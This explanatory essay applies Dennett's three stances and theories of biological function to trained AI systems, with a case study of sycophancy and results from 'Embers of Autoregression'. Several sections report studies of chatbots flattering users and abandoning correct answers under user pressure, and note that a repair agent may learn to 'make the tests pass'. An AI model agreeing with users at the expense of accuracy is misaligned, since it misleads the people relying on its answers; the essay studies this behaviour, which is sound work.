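# When to explain an AI by what it was trained to do, and when by its goals

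## Three ways to explain what an AI does

People explain what AI systems do in three main ways. A mechanism-level explanation traces the internal steps that turn an input into an output. A functional explanation, also called a design-level explanation, cites what someone built or trained the system to do. A goal-based explanation treats the system as choosing actions because it expects them to lead to some outcome. When a chess program moves its queen, for example, an engineer could list the calculations behind the move, say that its programmers built it to play the highest-scoring move, or say that the program wants to protect its king.

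All of these answers can be true of the same move, but they differ in how much one must know to use them. They can also lead to different predictions when conditions change, which matters to anyone predicting how a system will behave in untested conditions.

The division goes back to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three "stances" a person can take toward an object to predict its behavior. His *True Believers* (1981) applied them to alarm clocks, thermostats, clams and people.

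### The three stances

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. This requires no assumption about what the object is for, and in principle it always works, but it can be laborious. Dennett thought that predicting a chess computer's reply this way would be "a pointless and herculean labor".

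The design stance saves most of that effort. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at where the alarm hand points, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This prediction assumes that the clock has a certain design and that its parts are doing their jobs, and it fails when they are not. Dennett remarked that one has to go back to the physical stance to predict what an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium will do. Similarly, no wiring diagram describes an amplifier that has partly melted.

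Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants based on those beliefs. Dennett's main example is the chess computer. By 1971 the best programs were already too complicated for their own designers to predict from the design, but an opponent could still anticipate a program's move by working out what the best move would be. In a typical position, this narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

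The design stance assumes that a machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is a good one. The intentional stance therefore fails when the system is not rational, even if nothing has broken. For example, a chess program that looks exactly six moves ahead may choose a line that loses on the seventh. The program is working as designed, but an opponent who expected the best move would have predicted wrongly. Dennett considered the choice of stance a practical one, and thought the intentional stance suited someone playing against the computer, the design stance someone redesigning it, and the physical stance someone repairing it.

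People can also ascribe too much to a system because doing so makes it easy to predict. Dennett denied that a thermostat has any concept of heat, though one can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. His reason was that the same device, wired to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He also argued that a purely physical account can miss something real. Martians who could compute the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's office would foresee each finger movement as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

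Dennett's categories need one adjustment to fit modern AI. He counted following a program's instructions step by step as using the design stance, because a programmer had given each step a task. No programmer assigned tasks to the steps inside a trained network, so tracing them is closer to the physical stance a repairman takes.

### How training shapes a network

Today's chatbots run on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which set how strongly each intermediate result affects the next. The weights start out random, so the output is noise until training adjusts them.

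To train a language model, engineers feed the network a stretch of text and have it give a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which is a word or a piece of one). They then compute the loss, a single number that is larger the worse the output was. For next-word prediction the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If p was 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and if p was 0.01 it is about 4.6. Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each weight w, the computer calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss L rises as w rises, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

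w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Over a very large body of text, these small steps turn noise into fluent prose.

Reinforcement learning uses a score in place of a known right answer. The network produces a whole reply, or a series of actions, and receives a number called the reward. The update then makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. In the simplest version,

w ← w + η · R · ∂ log p(reply)/∂w

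where R is the reward and p(reply) is the probability the network gave to the reply it produced. For chatbots, R often comes from a second network that engineers trained to imitate human raters choosing between pairs of replies. Note where the reward enters: it scales a change to the weights. It need not appear anywhere in what the network computes, and a chatbot in ordinary use typically receives none.

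Both procedures depend only on what the network does with its training inputs. Generalization is how a trained system behaves on new inputs. Training determines this only indirectly, because many different settings of the weights can do equally well on the training examples but give different outputs elsewhere. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network that responds to the animal's shape and a network that responds to the green background will both label those photographs correctly, but they will label a photograph of a cow on a beach differently.

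### A design that nobody drew up

The design stance suits an alarm clock because an engineer gave each gear its job. With a neural network, engineers choose the overall layout, the data and the loss, and gradient descent sets the weights. Nobody assigned a job to any particular weight, and for most weights nobody knows what they do.

How much this matters depends on what the design stance assumes, which Dennett's writings leave unclear. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) identified two versions in those writings. The weaker version assumes only that the parts have functions relative to some purpose. The maker's intentions don't matter, as when somebody uses an old flat-iron as a doorstop. The stronger version also assumes a designer with goals and beliefs, and tries to reconstruct what they had in mind. Vermaas and colleagues proposed keeping both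 versions under separate names. They pointed out that the stronger version assumes more than the intentional stance does, so the design stance no longer fits neatly between the physical and intentional stances.

For a chatbot, the stronger version yields the intended function, meaning what the makers wanted the system to do. This is a poor guide wherever the training process rewarded something else. A company may want true answers, but if raters prefer answers that flatter them, flattering answers earn the reward. So for trained systems "what it was designed to do" has to become "what training shaped it to do". There is a precedent in biology. Dennett argued that on a distant planet, evidence of natural selection would be reason enough to treat the inhabitants as well designed for their surroundings, although no one had designed them. (What exactly gives an undesigned part its function is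 a matter of dispute among philosophers of biology.)

The revised wording also helps to keep the levels separate. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* gives two cases where people confuse them. "GPT is just a text predictor" is a fair design-level description of a language model, but the word "just" adds the claim that no other kind of explanation could be useful, which needs its own support. Researchers also often speak of agents trained by reinforcement learning as having the goal of getting reward. The agents might have that goal, but the fact that engineers used reward to train them does not show that they do.

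Some writers doubt that the middle level, the design stance, is worth keeping. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, accepts it for a toaster but expects it to become unmanageable in everyday use of general-purpose machines, which have too many functions to learn. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, another forum post, goes further and calls the intentional stance practically indispensable for judging language models by their behaviour, since their outputs resemble a person's and their developers never coded the solutions. This seems right for casual use, but it is less persuasive for prediction in unfamiliar conditions, where one cannot assume that a model will resemble a person. A commenter on the post raised a related objection that language models still invent facts, and that intentional predictions fail when they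 do.

### A chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's views at the expense of accuracy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user simply stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

A mechanism-level explanation is available for some small models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) took science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the copying began to work at around layer 12,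 although the model does not retrieve an answer until layer 17. The opinion is therefore present before retrieval starts, and it biases what the model retrieves. A few early attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carry the opinion. Switching off a small set of them removed most of the agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models tested, more heads carried the opinion.

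The functional explanation is based on the training signal. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) recounts that both human raters and the networks that imitate them give higher scores to replies that affirm the user, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Most people would give the goal-based explanation, that the chatbot agrees because it wants the user's approval and believes agreeing is the way to get it.

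If the user's opinion is removed and nothing replaces it, the three explanations hardly differ on a neutral factual question. The early heads have no opinion to carry, the trained agreement has nothing to act on, and a model that seeks approval has no hint of which answer would win it. All three lead us to expect the model's ordinary answer. They lead to different expectations when some other pressure replaces the user's opinion.

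The functional explanation first needs to be more precise. If most of the claims in training conversations came from users, a habit of agreeing with users would have earned about as much reward as a habit of accepting anyone's claims. As with the cow on the grass, only new conditions can show which habit the model acquired. Shapira and colleagues tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic under such conditions. They chose multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied who supported it and who would see the reply.

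| Change to the prompt | Expected if the model seeks the user's approval | Expected if training left a habit of taking up claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook or expert backs the wrong answer, and the user gives no opinion | Little shift | A shift, larger for sources that look reliable | Models shifted far more often than for the user's own opinion |
| The user and a more credible source back different wrong answers | Models side with the user | Models side with the source | Models that changed their answer sided more often with the source |
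| The user gives an opinion, but only a private grader sees the reply | Less agreement | The same agreement | About the same agreement |

These results count against approval as the main driver, but two findings don't fit well with the rival explanation, that models weigh claims by how reliable the speaker seems. An unsupported claim moved the models somewhat more when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party. *When Truth Is Overridden* also found that it made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. But that paper tested older models, and a user's claim of expertise may carry less weight than a textbook.

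Models often abandon a correct answer even when the user names no other answer and only expresses doubt, ending with "Are you sure?" A mechanism-level explanation based on the early heads alone would not predict this, since the user has given no opinion for them to carry. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the ten most influential heads were the same as before, and that several of the heads involved appear to suppress the original answer. By contrast, eight of ten were the same when the user described the wrong answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it. So the detailed account of the first mechanism did not carry over to the case where the user only expresses doubt. The approval explanation covers both cases, and so does a trained habit of giving way when challenged.

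### Choosing between explanations

One can always find a goal that fits a thing's behaviour. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, then it would be rational for it to stay put, and it does. This explanation fails because it adds no new predictions. The audience already knew the lectern would stay put, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit that behaviour.

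This suggests judging explanations by how accurately they predict new behaviour, relative to the assumptions they need. The behaviour must be new because one can fit goals to past behaviour after the fact. Assumptions matter because one can reconcile almost any explanation with a failed prediction by adding enough of them. One can formalise the comparison by scoring a model of the system as an agent against a model of it as a simple device, but the informal version is already of some use in explaining sycophancy.

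To confirm that the models understood the note about who would see the reply and could act on it, Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the answer, and gave them a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user saw the response. These checks address one reply a defender of the approval explanation could make to the private-grader result, that the models ignored the note. A goal of winning approval from any grader would also give the models no reason to repeat the user's mistake, because they were told that only factual correctness would score, unless they also took the user to be right. Their goal would then be to answer correctly, combined with too much trust in what people say. That explanation fits the results, but on these tests it predicts nothing beyond what the trained habit predicts, and it also assumes that the model is choosing answers for the sake of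 an outcome.

If the habit explanation is right, a model that resists users' suggestions should also resist good sources, which a desire to please users does not imply. Shapira and colleagues checked this with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Instructions that warned the models only about deferring to users also made them adopt fewer suggestions from reliable sources. These results concern factual questions. For excessive praise of a user's work, or validation of a user's moral views, the researchers found no consistent sign of a shared mechanism, and the approval explanation may still account for those behaviors better.

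## Deciding what function a trained system has

The functional explanation of sycophancy was based on what raters rewarded, which may not be what the company wanted from its chatbot. The chatbot's function could be either of these, or it could be what its agreeable answers contribute to the product around it. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over the same ambiguity in the functions of organs, which nobody designed. Their distinctions also apply to trained networks, with some adjustments.

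### Three meanings of "function"

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but most people would say its function is to pump. The usual explanation is historical. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) tied functions to past selection. On Neander's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise, so pumping is the heart's selected-effect function.

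Robert Cummins (1975) defined a part's function as what it contributes to something the whole system can do, regardless of the part's history. This causal-role function depends on which capacity one has chosen to explain. The heart's function is pumping if one is explaining circulation, but thumping if one is explaining a doctor's ability to detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope.

An intended function is what the makers wanted. A heart has none, though a mechanical heart pump does.

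These notions of function treat failure differently. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the selected-effect function of secreting it, so the gland is malfunctioning. But it has lost that causal role, because a causal role consists of what a part can actually do. Intended functions also survive failure, since a pump that never worked was still meant to pump. Some defenders of causal roles reply that biology does not need the concept of malfunction, and others define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. Neither reply helps much with a chatbot that flatters nearly everyone, because its usual behaviour is what is worrying.

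Take again the chatbot whose developers want true and useful answers but whose raters favour replies that agree with them.

| | Intended function | Selected-effect function | Causal-role function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the makers want it to do? | Which past effects explain why it is still there? | What does it contribute now to something the larger system can do? |
| Evidence | Specifications and statements of the makers | The record of selection or training | Experiments on the present system |
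| Heart | None | Pumping | Pumping, for circulation; thumping, for diagnosis by stethoscope |
| Chatbot | Giving true and useful answers | Giving answers that raters score highly | Depends on the product, for example keeping subscribers |

When this chatbot tells a user that a wrong date is right, it fails by its developers' standard but does what training reinforced. The answer may help keep a customer in a subscription product, but it only introduces an error in a fact-checking tool. Two engineers can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether sycophancy is a malfunction.

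### Whether training is a kind of selection

Calling the raters' approval a selected effect assumes that training is a form of selection. Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, some leaving more copies than others, but gradient descent adjusts a single network without producing variants.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection, and hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation that selection needs, with gradient descent strengthening the patterns among them that reduce error and weakening the rest. This comparison is loose, because gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight and often gives it a new value, rather than only keeping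 or discarding what chance supplied.

Justin Garson's account (2011, 2019) fits better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues for loosening the notion of selection to include differential retention, even without differential replication. For example, some connections in a brain last and others disappear because of what they do, though none of them copies itself. Training similarly retains arrangements of weights that lower the loss and overwrites arrangements that raise it.

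Training retains a weight when the slope ∂L/∂w is zero, which can happen in two ways. The weight may have no influence on the loss, so the updates never change it. Or it may sit at a value where a move in either direction would raise the loss, so when a few unusual training examples push it away, later updates push it back. Only a weight of the second kind stays because of its effects. Similarly, biologists regard a trait that every member of a species already has as still under selection as long as selection keeps removing harmful mutations. So a feature's survival through training does not show that it has a selected-effect function. One also needs reason to think that training would have changed the feature if it had done something else.

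According to Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Nicholas Shea (2018) listed the processes that confer functions rather than looking for one general formula. His list includes both natural selection and learning from feedback. Each can stabilise a feature, meaning that the feature persists because of its effects. The feature's function is then to produce those effects.

Butlin combines the two approaches. He starts from the selected-effects theory, citing Garson, and follows Shea in letting learning play the role of selection. He describes evolution and machine learning with one scheme, in which an entity has features that can persist or change, receives inputs from an environment, and produces outputs that affect that environment, and feedback determines which features persist. In evolution the entity is a population and the features are traits, while in machine learning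 the entity is one system and the features are combinations of weights or dispositions to behave. Butlin grants that the analogy is imperfect. But on this scheme the lack of competing variants does not matter, because features persist or change through feedback that depends on what they do.

Variants do exist at another level, since developers try many designs and training runs and release few of the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that such choices make AI systems products of selection at least as much as other human artefacts are.

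### A leaking hose, a lucky network and a copied file

Christopher Boorse (1976) described a leaking gas hose whose gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, so the leak persists because of one of its own effects. On Wright's formula, poisoning repairers would be the leak's function, which seems absurd. An account on which training gives systems functions must not imply that the leak has one.

Requiring differential retention excludes the original case, since there is only one leak and nothing to compare it with. But it doesn't exclude the fast leaks in a factory full of leaking hoses, where workers mend the slow leaks and collapse before they can mend the fast ones. The fast leaks then outlast the slow ones because of what they do. Shea's list leaves out the leaks in both cases because, he argues, natural selection and learning build complex systems able to bring about outcomes robustly,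 and a leak is not such a system. Butlin adds that ways of learning have functions themselves, because evolution or engineers produced them. Engineers run gradient descent to keep what lowers the loss, but nobody set up the hoses and workers to preserve useful leaks. A trained network is therefore a much better candidate for having functions than the hose is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. (The name comes from a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and produces a perfect duplicate of a person.) They conclude that its internal states have no functions, because no selection or learning shaped them.

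Many people will find this hard to accept, since the two models would respond to every prompt in the same way. The verdict makes no difference to prediction. Knowing how a model was trained helps predict its behavior only because the training is evidence about the weights, and someone who could fully interpret the weights would not need that evidence. In practice, nobody can fully interpret them. Nobody will encounter a Swamp LLM either. If a model has eight billion 16-bit weights and each bit were set by a coin toss, the chance of matching the trained model's weights would be one in 2 to the power of 128 billion.

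A company runs its chatbot by copying one file of trained weights onto many machines, so the copies themselves never went through training. They still have selected-effect functions, because Neander's definition refers to what earlier items of the same type did. Similarly, a newborn's heart has pumped very little, but it gets its function from its ancestors' hearts. Millikan also allowed a new item to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. A copy differs from the lucky network, even if their weights are the same, because the copy's weights came from training.

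Retraining raises a different problem, because successive stages of training may favour different things. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. To handle such cases, Paul Griffiths (1993) and Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) proposed that only recent selection counts towards a trait's function. If a developer finds its chatbot flattering people and trains it further with raters who mark flattery down, then by this rule flattery is no longer part of the chatbot's function.

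The new training may not have removed all the flattery. If all the new training conversations were in English, and flattery in Thai depends partly on weights that those conversations hardly affect, the Thai flattery will survive from the earlier stage. Someone predicting the system's behaviour should therefore list the training stages in order and identify, for each behaviour, the last stage likely to have changed it.

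### Flies or small dark things

Even a complete record of selection can leave it unclear what function something has. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and where its ancestors lived those things were flies, so selection could have favoured catching flies or catching small, dark, moving things. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever relate Jerry Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies are small dark flying things, the two functions seem to be biologically identical. The choice matters when the frog swallows a pellet that somebody flicks past it, because something has gone wrong if the function is to catch flies, but not if it is to catch small, dark, moving things.

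According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers this by asking how snapping helped the frog's ancestors. The prey-catching system helped them only when it supplied food, so the signal from the eye stands for frog food, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Critics objected that the ancestors also needed the fly to be free of infection and no crow to be nearby, so by the same reasoning the signal should stand for those conditions too. Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so detecting them cannot be the eye's function. This reply is not entirely satisfying, because a pellet can look the same to the frog as a fly does.

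Fred Dretske found a related ambiguity in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters also takes them down to the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. We can say that the magnets failed to indicate low oxygen, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field, and the bacteria's history supports both descriptions. Dretske suggested that the ambiguity disappears only if a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed set of cues fits its history as well as the thing itself does. Philosophers still dispute whether this works.

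Trained networks have the same ambiguity, as in the example of the cow on the grass. Two rules that give the same output for every training input have the same training loss, so which one a network learns depends on other things, such as its starting weights and architecture.

An engineer has an advantage over a biologist because training data can be searched. The descriptions "give true answers" and "give answers that raters approve of" coincide as long as the raters are right. Wherever a rater preferred a false reply, that reply was rewarded, which is evidence for the second description over the first. If the reward came from a second network that imitates the raters, there will also be replies that this network scored highly but the raters would have disliked. These support a third description, "give answers that the imitating network scores highly". Searching for such disagreements is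 an easy way to eliminate some descriptions before running any test. All the remaining descriptions should be kept, because they may lead to different behaviour in new conditions.

### Having a function and having a goal

The heart has a function, but hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Butlin argues that having a goal also depends on the kind of learning behind a system's behaviour. He compares AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games. During training, AlexNet classifies a photograph, and the training algorithm compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts its weights. AlexNet's answer does not affect which photograph it receives next. DQN receives the picture on the screen and makes a move, then receives the change in the score and a new picture, which depends partly on the move.

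A move in such a game may earn nothing at once and still lead somewhere valuable. DQN can learn this because it estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, it shifts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there by current estimates, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Take a game in which a player can collect 1 point in the first room and finish, or go through a door, for no points, to a second room where a lever gives 10. Let all estimates start at 0, let γ be 0.9, and let each correction cover half of the error. The first pull of the lever produces an error of 10, so the lever's estimate rises to 5. The next time the system goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the door's estimate rises to 2.25.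 That is already more than the point on offer in the first room. Credit for the lever has passed back to the door.

For Butlin, a system has goals, and is an agent, when a certain kind of learning has shaped its behaviour. The system must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs, and the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet has the function of classifying images but has no goals. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally has no goals either, because its choices never change the situation it faces next. A game-playing system still qualifies after engineers stop training it, because its moves still come from the right kind of learning.

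On Butlin's account, whether a system has goals depends on its history, as with selected-effect functions. If engineers trained a classifier to reproduce DQN's recorded moves, it would play equally well, but Butlin would still deny that it has goals, because it was trained to match those moves regardless of what they led to. He says his account is not meant to cover a person's having a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. Beyond Butlin's condition, a goal-based explanation requires that the system choose an action because it takes the action to lead to some outcome. DQN satisfies his condition, but it might keep going through the door for some time after somebody had disconnected the lever.

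Butlin applied the condition to language models in 2022, using GPT-3 and PaLM as examples. In next-word training, the feedback is the correct word, and the model's guess doesn't affect what it sees next. He concluded that models trained only this way are not agents, even though in use each word they produce becomes part of their next input. He mentioned that developers sometimes then apply reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT, but his conclusion was about models before that step.

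That further step is now a standard part of making a chatbot, and it changes the answer. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the simple reinforcement-learning update from the previous section becomes

w ← w + η · R · Σₜ ∂ log p(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)/∂w

The reward R for the finished reply multiplies the term for every token, including early ones that only set up later ones. If each token counts as an output, the learning is sensitive to instrumental value. If the whole reply counts as one output and the exchange ends there, the case is closer to the slot machines. Butlin's condition does not determine whether to count each token or the whole reply as an output.

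The choice of unit matters much less for models that learn from tasks with many steps. A model being trained to repair software may run a program, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again, and it is rewarded only if the final version passes its tests. Its actions change what it sees next, and an action that earns nothing by itself, such as opening the right file, becomes more probable because success followed it. The update does not require the model to represent where its actions lead, but Butlin accepted a comparable method, Monte Carlo control, as sufficient for agency. That method averages the total reward that followed each action. By Butlin's standard, language models trained this way have goals.

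He also held that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. This suggests asking about a language model's behaviours individually. Its spelling presumably comes from predicting text, while its habit of running the tests before handing in a repair may well come from reinforcement learning. The goal remains as open as the frog's function, because "repair the program" and "make the tests pass" fit the same rewards whenever the tests are good.

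### Whether theories of AI representation need history

Philosophers also use these notions to decide what a network's internal states represent, if they represent anything. A representation must be able to be wrong, and correlation alone does not allow for that. If cats usually trigger a certain state in a person, and a small fox once triggers it too, then a purely causal account implies that the state means "cat or small fox" and was right about the fox. The state was wrong about the fox if its function is to indicate cats.

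Coelho Mollo and Millière determine the function of a language model's internal state from its history. On their view, the state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning favoured it for doing so. The states of a model trained only on text can carry such information because people who live in the world wrote the text. To show that learning can favour states for carrying it, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to training on human preferences. When developers reward factual accuracy, success depends on facts outside language, and states that help the model to be accurate acquire the function of tracking those facts. More tentatively, they argue that training to predict text can be enough in restricted domains such as the moves of a board game, where keeping track of the board makes the next move easier to predict.

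The argument from preferences depends on what the raters rewarded. If they rewarded answers they believed, the record supports "track what raters believe" at least as well as "track the facts". Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about the determinacy of content misguided once one treats theories of representation as scientific explanations. But the difference between tracking facts and tracking beliefs is empirical, and it matters to anyone who has to predict a chatbot's behaviour.

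Iwan Williams argued against the historical approach in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper on the 2026 conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Williams points out that AI systems are artefacts, so the intentions of the people who make and use them may determine their functions. He proposes "deployment functions": a system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function whatever it was trained on. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly claims that the meaning of a language model's sentences depends on its designers' intention for it to produce true and relevant sentences.

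Engineers do not know what most parts of a network do, so they cannot intend functions for them. Hurshman (2024) concluded that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals contribute to that. On this view, a part of a network likewise has a function if it contributes to what people use the whole system for. The proposal combines an intended function for the system with causal roles for its parts. The intention determines what counts as failure, which causal roles alone cannot do.

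Williams's main argument for deployment functions is that they are more useful, because researchers who study the insides of networks mostly want to predict and correct failures in the tasks people now use the models for, which may differ from the role that training stabilised. This is a good reason to prefer deployment functions when deciding what counts as an error, but a weaker one when predicting errors, because a new use does not alter the weights. If a company installs a flattering chatbot as a fact-checker, the chatbot has a new deployment function but still gives the same answers to the same prompts. A model can also have different deployment functions for different users. If one customer uses it to check history and another to write historical fiction, the same invented battle is a failure for the first and a success for the second.

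Coelho Mollo and Millière defend historical accounts of function but are not fully committed to them. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they say that they relied on theories developed for biological systems, and that the best theory for artificial networks may turn out to be substantially different. They say any such theory should explain error and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on internal states. Williams's proposal explains error well. To predict the effects of interventions, researchers would want to know both how a state arose and what it does now.

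### Which notion to use

Suppose an investigator has to report on a chatbot that praised a business plan that was bound to lose money. Whether the praise was a fault depends on the chatbot's intended function, which the investigator can look for in the developer's published specification or the customer's contract. If the developer and the customer wanted different things, the investigator should state whose intention the report applies.

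The investigator needs the selected-effect function to explain why the chatbot praises bad plans and to form a first expectation of what it will do with plans unlike any in its training. To identify that function, the investigator has to find out what each stage of training rewarded and keep every description that the record does not rule out. Before adding that the chatbot wants to please, the investigator should check whether its training could have taught it that one output leads to another. Even if it could have, this does not show that the chatbot acts for the sake of an outcome.

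Before changing the system, a developer most needs to know the disposition's causal role. The disposition to praise may also be what makes the chatbot patient with beginners. If so, training it away would also lose that patience, which the developer wants to keep. The developer can find this out by experimenting on the current model, but not from the disposition's history.

Leaving the word "function" out of the final report also helps, because "its function is to review business plans" could mean any of three claims that need different evidence: "the developer wanted honest reviews", "raters preferred encouraging reviews" or "encouraging reviews bring customers back".

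## Predicting behaviour from what a system was trained to do

Knowing what training rewarded is most useful when it lets us predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for making such predictions about language models and tries it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that were then among the strongest. The paper calls this procedure the teleological approach, but it uses a model's "goal" to mean only the task that engineers trained the model on, so its explanations are functional.

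### From training task to prediction

The procedure starts from a system's training task, training data and architecture. For GPT-4, these are next-word prediction, text from the Internet, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Researchers then work out what sort of solution would do well at that task on that data, look for uses of the system where such a solution would go wrong, and predict errors there. They need access to the model only to test the prediction.

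The idea comes from cognitive science. David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that one can analyse an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He called the first the computational level, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places the work of McCoy and colleagues there. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson added a method he called rational analysis. The researcher specifies what a mind has to achieve, the environment it works in and the limits on its computation, then derives the behaviour that would suit them. McCoy and colleagues replace these three things with the training task, the training data and the architecture.

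Biologists reason in much the same way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried food. Biologists would therefore expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and in tests they do.

For language models, the main prediction follows from a short piece of probability theory. A model answering a question has to find the output with the highest P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

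P(input | output) × P(output)

where P(output) is how likely that text is in general, whatever the question. If a task has only one right answer, P(output) should make no difference, because P(input | output) is zero for every wrong answer. But a network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Take a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and suppose it ends with "a bridge of their bjy". The last word decodes to "owl". Say the model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.02 if the word is "own", but "own" is a thousand times as likely after "their". The two products are then in the ratio 0.95 to 20, and the model will answer "own". McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model calculates these two factors, only that it should behave much as if it did.

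They therefore expected more errors when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, and more on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, because the network has seen fewer examples of the rare tasks. They expected unlikely input to increase errors too, but by less. All of these predictions are comparative, so none implies that a model cannot do a task.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

The researchers chose eleven tasks, most of which a person could do with a simple fixed procedure. To vary how likely the answer was, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with odd but grammatical ones, and then shuffled the words of those altered sentences to make a jumble. To estimate how common a task was, they counted mentions of it in large public collections of web text, which stood in for OpenAI's unpublished training data. They asked for answers directly, without step-by-step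 reasoning. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Version expected to be easier | Accuracy | Version expected to be harder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | The answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | The answer is a jumble of words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | The answer is a jumble of words | 53% |
| Put English into Pig Latin | The most common variant | 42% | A rare variant | 23% |
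| Decode a shift cipher | Letters moved by 1 | 82% | Letters moved by 2 | 2% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel, so none seems more complex than the others.

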